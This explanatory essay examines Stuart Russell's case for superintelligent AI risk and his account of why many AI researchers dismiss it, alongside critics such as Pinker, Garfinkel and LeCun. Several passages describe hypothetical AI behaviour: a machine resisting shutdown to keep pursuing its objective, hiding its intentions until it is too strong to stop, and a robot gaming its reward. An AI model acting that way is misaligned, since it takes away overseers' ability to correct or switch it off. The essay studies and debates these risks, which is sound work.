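# Stuart Russell's explanation of why AI researchers dismiss AI risk

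## Russell's warning and the arguments he was answering

Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the standard AI textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Peter Norvig. Since 2014 he has warned publicly that machines far more capable than people could escape human control. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) made that case at book length and argued that many of his colleagues dismiss the danger because they are defending AI, not because they have good arguments against it.

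### The warning

Russell objects to what he calls the standard model of building machines, in which humans supply a fixed objective and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. He points out that the same approach is common well outside AI. Control engineers minimise a cost function, statisticians minimise a loss function, and economists design policies to maximise utility.

People cannot list everything they care about, so any objective they write for a machine will leave things out. A machine optimising that objective will give up any amount of what is missing for a slight gain in what is included. A weak machine does limited harm this way, because people notice and correct it. Superintelligent AI, meaning AI that makes better decisions than humans across nearly all fields, could pursue its objective in ways nobody had foreseen, and people might be unable to stop it. The same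 gap in the objective therefore does more damage as the machine improves, a point the mathematician Norbert Wiener made in 1960 after seeing a checkers program learn to outplay the man who wrote it.

Russell's everyday example is the social media feed. He argues that the algorithms companies set to maximise clicks learned to push users towards more extreme views, because people with extreme views click more predictably. The evidence for this is weaker than he suggests. In *Book Review: Human Compatible*, an otherwise admiring review, Scott Alexander (2020) cited studies in which YouTube's recommendations did not radicalise viewers, though he added that older versions of the algorithm may have been worse.

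Russell argues that switching the machine off would fail as a remedy, because almost any objective gives a machine a reason to stay on, even if it has no wish to live. A machine with the objective of computing digits of pi, for example, can't compute any while it is off. A machine capable enough to work this out could also take precautions before anyone tried to switch it off. Russell counts the outcome as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of control over humanity's future.

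In 2019, Russell thought superintelligent AI was quite unlikely to arrive within the next few years. He also thought the flaw could be fixed by building machines that are uncertain about what people want and so ask permission, accept correction and allow themselves to be switched off.

### The dismissals and Russell's replies

In the book, Russell sorts the responses he had met from technical audiences into denial (the problem is not real), deflection (it is real, but nobody should work on it, or perhaps even mention it) and instant solutions ("can't we just...?"). "Denial" is his word for dismissing the risk with arguments that he thinks fail. A neutral word is "doubters", meaning people who judge the risk from superintelligent AI to be negligible, or not worth work now. In October 2019, Russell drew on the same chapter for an article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, *Many Experts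 Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, in which he dropped the three categories and put nearly everything under denial. That is a little unfair to some of the doubters, because someone who proposes an off switch has at least accepted that there might be a danger.

Russell attributes the crudest arguments on his list to well-known AI researchers, whom he leaves unnamed to spare them embarrassment. One argument is that superhuman AI is no worry because electronic calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and did not take over the world. Russell replies that skill at arithmetic does not equip anything to take over the world. Another is that machines will never kill millions of people because they never have, to which he replies that everything that happens has a first time. A third is that fears of superintelligence are overblown because no physical quantity, including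 intelligence, can be infinite. He replies that a machine need not be infinitely intelligent to be dangerous. Because Russell withheld the names, readers cannot check whether the arguments were carefully considered or just quips at a conference.

Russell says the most common response among AI researchers is that "we can always just switch it off." Alan Turing had raised this possibility himself, without much faith in it. Russell answers that a superintelligent machine will already have thought of the switch. He compares relying on it to trying to beat AlphaGo, the program that defeated the world's best Go players, by putting stones on the right squares. His argument holds only if the machine is already far more capable than the people watching it, so they may still be able to switch off a weaker one.

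Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argued that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell agrees that intelligence has many dimensions, and that nobody can sensibly rank AlphaGo against Google's search engine. But chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, so by Kelly's reasoning nobody could call humans smarter than chimpanzees. Yet chimpanzees survive only because humans allow it, and humans did not have to be better on every dimension to gain that power. This is enough to refute Kelly's conclusion, though it leaves open which abilities a machine would need, and how many.

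Russell was most surprised by a claim from within the field that superhuman AI was probably impossible. It came from AI100, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford project that recruits a panel of experts every five years to answer the same standing questions about AI. The first panel wrote in 2016 that there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible." To Russell's knowledge, serious AI researchers had never before said in public that human-level or superhuman AI was impossible. He likened it to cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He complained that the panel gave no argument, and he could not see what evidence would show that no arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. As a precedent, he cited Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, who dismissed the prospect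 of atomic power as "moonshine" in September 1933. Within a day, Leo Szilard had thought of the neutron chain reaction.

Russell reads the panel's sentence more harshly than he needs to. The sentence opens with a reference to the movies, so "a race of superhuman robots" may mean the robot armies in films rather than software that makes better decisions than people. "Probably" is also weaker than "impossible". Still, the sentence was careless for a document of that standing. If Gillian Hadfield is right, the panel did not make up for it elsewhere. Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics whom ActuIA (2021) quoted when the second report came out, said the first had "only briefly addressed risks and challenges."

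Other doubters accept that superhuman AI is possible but say it is too far off to matter. Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher, compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replies that when to start work on a problem depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the danger will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. He also thinks Mars is a bad comparison, because nobody is moving billions of people there, while companies and governments are spending enormous sums to make AI more capable. He suggests comparing AI development to a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone will breathe there.

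A 2016 exchange shows how debate about when superintelligence will arrive can displace debate about whether it is dangerous. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked AI researchers when they expected it. When 67.5 percent answered "more than 25 years", he called that "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and presented the result as evidence that few experts saw a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that Russell had given that answer himself. He was still worried about the risk, but the survey had not asked about that.

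Etzioni also accused people who warn about AI of Luddism. He compared the warnings of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking to weavers throwing their shoes into mechanical looms, and attributed such fears to ignorance of what a new technology will do. Russell responds partly by listing Turing, Wiener, Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good, who all raised concerns and were all qualified to discuss AI. This answers the accusation of ignorance but proves nothing about the risk, since the doubters could list distinguished people of their own. His stronger response is that a nuclear engineer who wants to control the fission reaction is not against electricity, and that an industry that neglects its risks can lose its benefits too. Between 1991 and 2010, the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the yearly rate it had reached just before Chernobyl.

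The most substantial objections concern what a machine would aim at. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun argued that machines will have no urge to dominate unless somebody builds one in. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals would have to understand that it was causing people problems. Russell replies that the machine may well understand that people object, but it will carry on if its objective gives their objections no weight. He relies here on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A self-driving car, for example, does not start refusing certain addresses as it becomes a better driver. The thesis is close to true by definition for a machine that fits the standard model,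 so Brooks's best reply would be to deny that an advanced machine has to fit that model.

### How the dismissals stand in late 2026

Of the arguments Russell was answering, the claim that superhuman AI is impossible has held up worst. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) reported that AI models now outperform human baselines on PhD-level science questions and competition-level mathematics. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, had risen from 60 to nearly 100 percent. Beating people at set problems does not strictly prove that a machine could beat them at nearly everything. But the 2016 panel gave no argument for its "probably", and the results of the decade since count against its view.

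AI100's own experts now take AI risk more seriously too. The third panel published its report on 10 November 2026, and *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) lists Norvig, Russell's co-author, among its twelve members. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) includes among the panel's main findings that AI is already transforming mathematics and software development, fields once thought beyond its reach, and that "AI risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging." The finding about risks does not specify superintelligence, but its tone is very different from that of 2016, and it makes it hard to keep treating concern about AI as something only outsiders feel.

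The objection that AI risk is "too far off" is nearly as weak. The same panel wrote that few people had predicted, even five years earlier, where AI would be by 2026, and that the next five years should bring as much surprise if the pace holds. It also found that the method behind recent progress, building systems with ever more data and computing power, is running short of both. Doubters can fairly cite this as a reason to expect slower progress, but it doesn't show that the problem is too distant to worry about. Russell's estimate of "more than 25 years" may turn out to be too long, but his argument never depended on a date.

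Other disagreements are better founded and remain unresolved. The leading systems of 2026 learn first from vast amounts of human writing, and their makers do not simply write down one goal for them to pursue. A researcher can therefore accept every step of Russell's reasoning about fixed objectives and still doubt that it applies to these systems. It is also unsettled whether engineers will catch and correct small failures before a machine is capable enough to make a large one permanent. A weaker version of Kelly's point also still holds. A system can be superhuman at mathematics and mediocre at much else, and nobody knows which mix of abilities would give it power over people.

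The two camps of 2019 disagreed less about what to do than their language suggested. Russell ends his chapter with a joke from Alexander's blog, which Alexander quotes back in his review. In the joke, sceptics and believers both think that a couple of bright people should start on the problem and that nobody should panic or ban AI research, but they state the two points in opposite order.

### From bad arguments to hidden reasons

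Russell accepts that a reasonable objection to his warning may exist, but says he has "yet to see such an objection." He also asks why able people keep producing poor ones. In the magazine, where he discusses the AI100 sentence, he suspects that "the main reason is tribalism". In the book, he suspects both tribalism and a natural desire to be rid of an uncomfortable prospect, and he puts that desire ahead of tribalism.

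Russell uses "tribalism" to mean uniting against what people see as an attack on AI, as when a researcher hears someone mention a risk and responds as if they had proposed banning the research. Motivated reasoning is a broader term for reasoning biased towards the conclusion a person wants, usually without their noticing. For example, a smoker might find a flaw in every study that links cigarettes to cancer but none in the study that clears them. A conflict of interest is a financial or career stake in something a person has to judge. A surveyor whose fee depends on a sale going through has one, even if the survey is honest.

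Explaining why people hold a belief risks the genetic fallacy, which is rejecting a claim because of where it came from instead of asking whether it is true. For example, someone might call a car's safety rating false merely because the manufacturer published it. Russell largely avoids this fallacy because he answers the arguments before he explains why people made them.

Russell's difficulty is that showing an argument fails doesn't explain why anybody believed it. People give bad arguments for views they hold on better grounds, and they make honest mistakes, especially about machines that nobody has built. Russell's explanation holds only if the doubters had no better reasons than the ones he lists, and if loyalty or discomfort explains their bad arguments better than haste or error does.

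## Russell's explanation: defensiveness, group loyalty and industry interest

Russell's explanation is spread over the book, the magazine article, two long podcast interviews from June 2020 and later remarks to journalists. Together these amount to three claims: people who hear that their work may be dangerous defend themselves, members of a field defend the field, and people with money or a career in a product defend the product. These motives often occur together, but any one can be present without the others. A retired professor with no grants to lose may still resent the suggestion that a life's work was a mistake, and a company lawyer may play down a danger for money without resenting anything. The claims do not cover everyone on Russell's list, since Kelly and Pinker do not build AI.

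### Personal defensiveness

Russell explained the personal reaction most fully in *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, a June 2020 podcast interview with Robert Wiblin, then research director of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Wiblin asked whether Russell's standing was helping to convince machine-learning researchers. Russell would not speak for the 10,000 people who attend NeurIPS, a leading conference in the field, and suspected that they did not know what the argument was. He said "it's basically a defensive reaction" about a smaller group, the people who insist that there is nothing to worry about. His account therefore attributes some of the field's indifference to unfamiliarity rather than defensiveness.

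Russell says that when someone tells researchers their work could contribute to the end of the world, they deny it, then seize on the first argument that would let them stop worrying.

If that is right, the arguments should be numerous and poor, because nobody has tested them before using them. Russell used to list and refute them in his talks, but gave up when he reached about 28 because the list was taking too long. One person's arguments should also contradict each other, and Russell says he has seen this too. He says the same researcher will claim both that the field is going to achieve superintelligent AI and that such AI is impossible or centuries away. But he names nobody who holds both views, and he could have got a similar impression from two groups of researchers who each hold one of them.

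Russell's best example that names a researcher is an exchange on Facebook with LeCun, who worked for the company. By Russell's account, LeCun began by saying that nobody would be stupid enough to put a wrong objective into a powerful machine. Russell asked about maximising clicks, the objective Facebook had given its own feed. LeCun answered that Facebook no longer used it, and when Russell asked why, he said it had been the wrong objective. As Russell tells it, LeCun plainly lost the exchange. But LeCun's answer gives the doubters a decent argument that the company noticed its mistake and corrected it. Russell thinks Facebook adjusted the metric a little and left the harm in place.

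The defensive reaction is the most plausible of Russell's three claims, partly because it accuses nobody of lying or greed. People do fool themselves about dangerous work, even when it harms them. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of Thomas Midgley, the engineer behind leaded petrol. Midgley gave himself lead poisoning with the lead he insisted was safe. If he had only been protecting his income, he would have avoided exposure to it.

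Russell has a gentler explanation for Pinker, who has no AI work to defend. He told Wiblin that Pinker wants to be optimistic and to see the last few centuries as a story of progress, a wish Russell has some sympathy for. This is still motivated reasoning, but the motive is unrelated to AI research.

### Group loyalty

In the magazine, Russell calls tribalism an instinct to "circle the wagons" and admits that the AI100 panel's sentence is a strange result of it. It is strange to take the claim that superintelligent AI is possible as an insult to people who work on AI, and stranger to defend the field by saying it will never reach its goal.

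AI researchers may dismiss AI risk partly because they hear the claim as a threat. Russell told Wiblin that they do hear it this way, and that they immediately reply that he can't ban their research. Yet when John Delaney, a member of Congress, once asked him what legislation to pass, Russell had none to suggest. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, jumped to a similar conclusion in a public quarrel with Musk, saying that anyone arguing against AI was arguing against safer cars and better diagnosis of the sick.

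However, researchers who guessed in 2016 that talk of extinction would lead to calls for restrictions were right. In the same interview, Russell proposed a regulator for algorithms, loosely modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. By 2025 he was campaigning for regulation of AI in general. The guess has no bearing on whether the risk is real, so it is a poor reason to dismiss the risk. But it makes the researchers' united defence of their field look more like a political calculation and less like a tribal instinct.

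Group loyalty explains the AI100 sentence better than private guilt does, because the panel was writing for the public on behalf of a whole field. Russell has no evidence about how the panel came to write it, though, and says only "I suspect." The field also turned out to be open to persuasion. In the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat* (2020), a podcast debate between the two men, Russell quoted a letter in which a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence had written, "Five years ago, everyone thought Stuart was nuts, but Stuart was right." One letter isn't enough to show what a whole profession thought, but it supports Russell's memory of how colleagues treated him around 2015 and suggests that any group loyalty did not stop senior people from changing their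 minds.

### The cancer comparison

In the magazine, Russell imagined a group of cancer biologists disowning their goal. Speaking to Wiblin, he instead imagined one leading researcher, who runs whole institutes and controls billions of dollars in funding, announcing that curing cancer is impossible and all the effort has been futile. The funding makes the comparison stronger because the researcher raised it by promising a cure. Russell says AI researchers do the same thing "in order not to have to worry about the consequences of their own work."

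The comparison exposes an inconsistency between what researchers tell their funders and what they tell their critics, but it is weaker evidence that they are protecting a product. A company with a product to sell says that it is safe and does not usually say that it will never work. A researcher who calls superhuman AI impossible is disparaging the product to avoid blame for it, which looks more like personal defensiveness.

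Wiblin suggested that the researchers could reconcile their two beliefs by saying that full general intelligence will never arrive, but that the field will produce "fantastic limited tools" on the way. He doubted that they actually believed this. This position also weakens the comparison with cancer research. Oncologists often say that cancer is many diseases and that a single cure is unlikely, and nobody accuses them of betraying their funders, because better treatments are worth paying for.

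Russell replied with the example of researchers who build software to read textbooks. If a team spends 20 years getting a program to read one textbook, and does the job well, the program will have a general ability to read. It will then be able to read every textbook ever written, in every subject, "before lunch." The tools people most want also depend on general abilities. On this view, it is hard to build them and stop short of general intelligence, because a program that can read a physics book and design a better radio telescope, or read medical books and do a doctor's whole job, already has most of what general intelligence requires.

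Later events supported Russell's reply in one respect. Developers built their most useful systems by training them on enormous amounts of text in every subject, and the results were far more general than anything built for one book. Russell had not expected this. In the debate with Pinker that same month, he said that deep learning, the method behind those systems, seemed to lack what general intelligence needs, and that progress would stall without older ideas from AI. His argument also works only for tools whose usefulness depends on broad understanding, and Wiblin's researchers can still point to valuable programs that do one thing, such as reading X-rays.

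Russell also told Wiblin that the people working on textbooks suffer from an "imagination failure", working so hard on the next step that they never picture what success would mean. This plausibly explains why a researcher might dismiss the risk, but it involves no defensiveness, loyalty or money. Russell does not seem to notice that it competes with his main explanation.

### Interest in a product

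Russell's claim about interest goes back at least to 2015, when Robert Atkinson, president of a technology-policy think tank, accused people who worried about AI of "Luddite-induced paranoia". Russell replied with Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology. In *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (Russell and Tegmark, 2015), they wrote that Atkinson appeared to want researchers to hide potential risks to humanity rather than risk losing funding. The word "appears" acknowledges that this is their interpretation of Atkinson's advice, and their reply is not evidence that any researcher followed it.

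Better evidence comes from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. He reports in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) that some senior researchers got in touch after a paper appeared on how someone could deliberately build a malevolent AI. They were concerned about how such publications might affect the development and funding of AI research. These were practising scientists with the motive Russell describes. However, the account is brief and doesn't name them, and a person can worry about funding while accepting that the danger is real.

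Researchers who play down the risk to protect their funding may also be misjudging their own interest. Russell and Tegmark pointed out that AI had attracted more investment than ever in the two years since the argument about its dangers intensified, including a billion dollars for OpenAI. Russell often adds that Chernobyl ruined the nuclear industry, and he told Wiblin that makers of self-driving cars were angry with competitors whose cars had killed people, because the deaths had set back the whole industry. If he is right, an AI company that looked far enough ahead would want to hear about the risks. His explanation therefore works only if researchers and companies are short-sighted as well as self-interested, as plenty of industries have been.

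### Nuclear power, climate and tobacco

Yampolskiy explicitly charges that people in AI behave like tobacco and oil companies, the obvious precedents for an industry defending a harmful product. He makes the charge as his own and does not credit Russell, whose magazine article mentions neither tobacco nor oil. Unless an earlier statement by Russell turns up, the comparison in that form is Yampolskiy's. In the two podcasts, Russell makes several related comparisons, which are less damning and differ from one another.

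The closest comparison is with nuclear power. After telling the LeCun story to Pinker, Russell said that before Chernobyl and Fukushima, the nuclear industry had also assured everyone that its technology was "perfectly safe" and that "we're the experts". The people giving this assurance did have a product to protect, but Russell's point is about overconfidence. He stresses that the Japanese industry was sophisticated and cared about safety, but still failed. Pinker draws nearly the opposite lesson. He thinks irrational fear of nuclear power did more damage than the accidents, by keeping the world on fossil fuels. Russell is harsher when he likens Pinker's approach to safety to that of the Communist Party committee at Chernobyl, which kept saying that nothing bad was happening. But the committee had authority to protect and a disaster already under way, and neither is true of Pinker, a psychologist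 discussing future machines.

In his conversation with Wiblin, Russell says climate deniers told the public not to pay attention, "and they've won". He is answering the hope that society will fix a serious problem once it has noticed it, so he is describing how denial succeeds, not what motivates it. The comparison fits AI awkwardly, because climate specialists gave the warning and most of the denial came from outside their field, whereas Russell's complaint in 2020 was about denial among AI specialists.

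Russell uses the fossil fuel industry differently, to argue that powerful optimisers with bad objectives already exist. He borrows from the computer scientist Danny Hillis the idea that a corporation resembles an algorithm that maximises a badly chosen objective, roughly its future profits. By this account, the industry pursued its objective so effectively that it "outwitted" the rest of humanity, although people had warned about the danger a century ago. Its employees are parts of the algorithm, and their own wishes for the future hardly affect what it does. This account doesn't require anyone to lie, or even to be mistaken. Pinker thought the explanation was simpler: people like energy, fossil fuels are the most convenient source, and nobody has had to pay for the damage.

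The tobacco comparison is a much graver accusation than defensiveness. Yampolskiy writes that cigarette companies assured the public for years that their product was safe and not addictive, and that oil companies rejected concerns about the climate "despite knowing better." Those last words describe deliberately deceiving the public, whereas someone who reacts defensively believes what they are saying. Yampolskiy places self-deception alongside this deliberate deception when he turns from companies to individuals and quotes Upton Sinclair's remark about how hard it is to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on not understanding it.

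### Parallel explanations

Yampolskiy cites Russell's list of bad arguments and his description of how technical audiences react, but gives his own list of causes, which is longer and in places kinder to doubters. He says some doubters are experts in building AI, which does not make them experts in its safety. Some have not read the literature, and others have met only weak versions of the argument. He lists conflict of interest after these causes. He describes doubters as very smart and ethical people, though he also calls some of them deniers, a label he had been using since 2015.

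Seth Baum made the tobacco comparison independently, a year before Russell's book came out. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute presented his paper in *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (2018). Baum distinguishes intellectual scepticism, which aims at better understanding, from politicised scepticism, which serves some other end. His precedent for the latter is the "tobacco strategy" of the 1950s. According to AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, it began in December 1953, when cigarette executives met and decided to keep asking for more research instead of fighting the scientific findings directly. Baum feared that AI companies might one day use doubts about superintelligence in the same way to avoid regulation. But he judged that most of the scepticism he saw in 2018 was honest, a much more generous view than Russell's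 a year later.

In other work, which Yampolskiy quotes, Baum suggests a motive that Russell leaves out. Some people may reject the prospect of a machine that outperforms humans because it could threaten their sense of their own worth. This would apply to a novelist or a surgeon as much as to an AI researcher, so it could help explain doubters who have no stake in the field.

Other parallels are looser. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, compares scepticism about AI safety with scepticism about climate science, but only in that both could delay a response. In *Big Tech Is The New Big Tobacco*, the journalist David Sirota discusses a study, sent to him by Tegmark, in which researchers at Toronto and Harvard argue that technology companies use research funding to find and influence friendly academics, as tobacco companies did. Their claim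 is about the effect of money on universities, and it could be true even if no academic felt defensive about extinction.

Wiblin broadcast Russell's explanation, but he also raised the best objection to the cancer comparison. The others mostly worked independently, but their agreement is still weak support for Russell because nearly all of them were already worried about AI and everyone knew the history of tobacco.

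### From denial to fear of falling behind

By late 2025 Russell was talking less about researchers who deny the danger and more about company heads who admit it. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, he told Damian Whitworth (2025) about a conversation with the chief executive of a leading AI company, whom he would not name. The executive feared a machine running amok but could not slow down, because rivals would overtake the company.

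Two months later, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, Russell extended this to all the main companies. Bove (2026) reported in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* that Russell believes each of their chief executives "wants to disarm" but cannot do it "unilaterally", because competitors would take the company's place and investors would remove the executive. He now criticized governments most harshly, accusing them of a "total dereliction of duty" for letting private companies play Russian roulette with every human being. According to Madhyamam's *AI guru Stuart Russell warns of a Chernobyl-scale AI disaster without regulation*, some executives think the best realistic outcome is a Chernobyl-scale disaster, because it might finally push governments to regulate.

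In the earlier version of the explanation, a stake in AI stops people from seeing the danger, whereas in the later one the people with the largest stakes see it clearly but carry on, because if they stopped alone they would lose their position without reducing the danger. Economists call this a collective action problem, and it involves no motivated reasoning. Russell partly anticipated the later version in 2020, when he told Wiblin that some companies, including Microsoft, were saying that without regulation they had to behave immorally to compete. Hillis's picture of the corporation also fits the later version well, since the executives' own wishes hardly affect what their companies do.

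The new version depends heavily on private conversations that others can't check. It also suits the executives, because one who says "I would stop if the others did" can admit the danger without accepting the blame, and gives up nothing by saying it. Madhyamam reports Russell as saying that Dario Amodei of Anthropic is the only AI leader to have "stated this publicly". If "this" means the danger, the claim is wrong, because Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both signed a public statement in May 2023 on the risk of extinction. The claim is more plausible if "this" means a wish to slow down or stop.

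Russell has not withdrawn the older explanation, and Bove still reports him saying that many company heads ignore or gloss over the risks. But if the later account is even roughly accurate, a financial stake does not reliably produce denial, because by 2026 the people with the most to lose from admitting the danger were among those admitting it.

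## The case that the explanation is unfair or does harm

Russell's critics have mostly disputed his claims about machines rather than his account of their motives. LeCun, however, has publicly complained about how Russell described him. The other objections could be raised against any theory of other people's motives, and no prominent critic seems to have made them against Russell by name.

### What a motive can prove

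Russell mostly escapes the charge that he judges the doubters' motives instead of their claims, because he answers the claims first. But most readers can't check the arguments themselves and have to rely partly on what experts say. For these readers, the experts' motives are relevant.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the risk is real, then hears a researcher with a stake in AI dismiss it. Suppose such a researcher would dismiss the risk 80 percent of the time if it were real and 95 percent of the time if it were not. Across 100 cases where the risk is real and 100 where it is not, the researcher would dismiss it 175 times, and it would be real in 80 of those. The reader's estimate should therefore fall only from 50 percent to about 46.

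An expert with no stake in the answer might voice doubt 30 percent of the time if the risk were real and 90 percent of the time if it were not. In 200 cases, half with a real risk, the reader would hear doubt 120 times, and the risk would be real in 30 of those. Hearing doubt should therefore lower the reader's estimate that the risk is real from 50 percent to 25 percent.

When a researcher has a stake, their doubt is almost worthless as evidence, but it still counts slightly against the risk. If Russell is right about his colleagues, readers have a reason to discount their reassurances but not to be more frightened by them. Doubt would count in favour of the risk only if people voiced it more readily when the danger was real, as a company might if it began a campaign of denial after discovering that its product was deadly. If the first researcher's two rates were swapped, hearing the doubt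 would raise the reader's estimate from 50 percent to 54. Yampolskiy's comparison with tobacco and oil companies, which he says knew better, implies something like this. Russell's explanation doesn't, because his defensive researchers believe what they say.

Weak testimony can also add up. If ten researchers with a stake in AI each reached their doubts independently, a reader who was 50 percent confident that the risk is real should drop to about 15 percent. If the ten were repeating one another out of loyalty to the field, their testimony would count for little more than that of one researcher. Group loyalty would therefore reduce the value of a consensus among AI researchers more than private defensiveness would, and it is the part of Russell's explanation for which he has the least evidence.

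### Pinker, Shah and Garfinkel

Some people who know the arguments well, and whose careers don't depend on building AI, still reject all or part of them. The best-known is Pinker, who gave his reasons in the Future of Life Institute debate. He thinks the disaster stories depend on engineers foolish enough to give a machine one crude goal and control of the planet's infrastructure without testing it first. Real engineers, he argues, design a car with brakes and a catalytic converter as well as an engine. He also rejects the idea that even a tiny chance of extinction deserves enormous effort. By that logic, he says, clever people should be preparing for toxic killer gerbils when they could be working on climate change or nuclear war.

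Russell replied that the question about gerbils would be fair if the world were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding them. He also said that the number of goals a machine has makes no difference, because any list of goals amounts to a ranking of possible futures and will still be incomplete. Nobody now lists the colour of the sky among human values, but plenty of people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. As for testing, Intel checked its Pentium chip's arithmetic on billions of examples and still missed a fault that made it get some divisions wrong.

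Russell made the stronger argument about goals, and Pinker conceded that he had perhaps overestimated the common sense of the AI community. But their views were closer than the argument suggested. Russell said he did not find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, because people would probably get early warnings and then either solve the problem or restrict the technology. If Russell himself expects things to turn out well, someone with a little more faith in engineers could easily reach Pinker's view without a hidden reason.

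Pinker is not perfectly disinterested, given his attachment to the story of human progress. He can also be careless. Russell told Wiblin in the 80,000 Hours interview that Pinker had cited him as someone who was not at all worried about AI. Even so, Pinker's case shows that a doubter can have both reasons and a motive, and that finding the motive doesn't refute the reasons.

When Wiblin interviewed Russell, he raised the views of Rohin Shah, a doctoral student at Russell's own research centre in Berkeley. Wiblin had based his introduction to the interview on Shah's summary of *Human Compatible*. Shah expected AI to improve gradually, so that people could correct it along the way, and expected researchers to fix safety problems properly instead of patching over them. He also doubted that a machine would hide its intentions until it was too strong to stop. Wiblin suggested that people would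 notice less capable machines trying and failing to do this.

Russell answered "We might, yeah", then pointed out that people had noticed the harm done by social media and still had not fixed it. He said he thought the field would adopt safer methods, and attributed that view partly to his optimistic personality. He didn't speculate about why Shah disagreed with him, so he can clearly take a disagreement at face value.

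When Wiblin asked Russell how he was most likely to be mistaken, Russell rejected the suggestions he was given and began describing the harm done by social media, until Wiblin told him, "This is all why you're right." Russell later allowed that general-purpose AI might never arrive. But someone who finds it this hard to state the best case against his own view may not be the best judge of whether his opponents have a good case.

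Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examined the classic arguments for AI risk in unusual detail. His main target was Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he defended the orthogonality thesis against people who think a clever machine would know better than to do something terrible. But he said that in practice engineers make a machine more capable and shape its goals at the same time, and he rejected the picture in which they first make it superintelligent and then have to choose its goals before it is too late.

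Garfinkel's example is a cleaning robot. If its designers reward it only for removing dust, it will learn to rip open sofa cushions for the dust inside. The designers will see this long before the robot is superhuman, and nobody will buy one until the designers find a better way to convey what people want from a cleaner. Garfinkel admitted that the faults would be harder to spot in a machine that planned cities. He put the chance of a sudden, very large jump in AI's abilities below 10 percent, and said the number was somewhat made up.

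Part of this criticism does not apply to Russell, who told Wiblin that he had deliberately avoided basing his book on an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines at an accelerating pace. Wiblin also raised a point much like Garfinkel's, that aircraft had become safer as they became bigger. Russell replied that Chernobyl happened even though nuclear engineers had known exactly how dangerous their technology was.

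Russell could also say that Shah and Garfinkel aren't doubters, since both thought the problem worth working on. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel called AI safety a high-priority research area while also saying that he no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling. Russell's explanation is about people who insist that there is nothing to worry about, so these two don't refute it, but they do make it harder to apply. Both had chosen to work on the dangers of AI, so they had more to gain if the risk looked large than if it looked small. If they could find flaws in the case for the risk, an AI researcher who points to the same flaws may simply have noticed them.

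Garfinkel's interview also offers some support for Russell. According to Lempel and colleagues, very few sceptical experts had written out, point by point, where they thought the arguments went wrong. One would expect this if many doubters were reaching for the first reassuring thought, but also if they were busy and found the subject far-fetched.

### LeCun's words and Russell's retellings

Russell's best story about a named researcher, LeCun, does not match the written record. In 2019, LeCun and Tony Zador published an article arguing that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. LeCun shared it on Facebook, where Russell and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, joined the discussion. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces what they wrote. Russell told the story to Wiblin and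 to Pinker in June 2020, and in both versions LeCun refutes himself.

| | The 2019 thread | Russell's retellings |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun's claim | It would be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives "without some safeguard terms" | It would be "extremely stupid" to put an incorrect objective into a powerful machine |
| Mistakes | LeCun writes that there will be mistakes, as there were with early airliners and cars | Left out |
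| Facebook and clicks | LeCun says Facebook changed its objective, as an example of how people correct one | LeCun says Facebook no longer uses clicks, as a way out of Russell's challenge |
| Why Facebook changed | Russell answers his own question: "Because it was the wrong objective function" | LeCun gives this answer |

Russell is right on the point that matters most for the argument about machines, which is that Facebook gave an objective to a system used by billions of people and later dropped that objective. LeCun more or less granted this in the thread, calling the episode unremarkable and saying that people take measures when bad side effects appear. Russell's inference that the objective had been wrong is fair, but LeCun did not admit it.

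Russell left out most of LeCun's position, which was that nobody can foresee every consequence of an objective, so people must be able to change it when something goes wrong. LeCun thought the remaining disagreement was about how likely anyone was to accidentally build a machine with enough power to threaten humanity and a bad objective that nobody could change. Russell has an answer to this, since he thinks a capable machine would resist the change, but LeCun had not contradicted himself.

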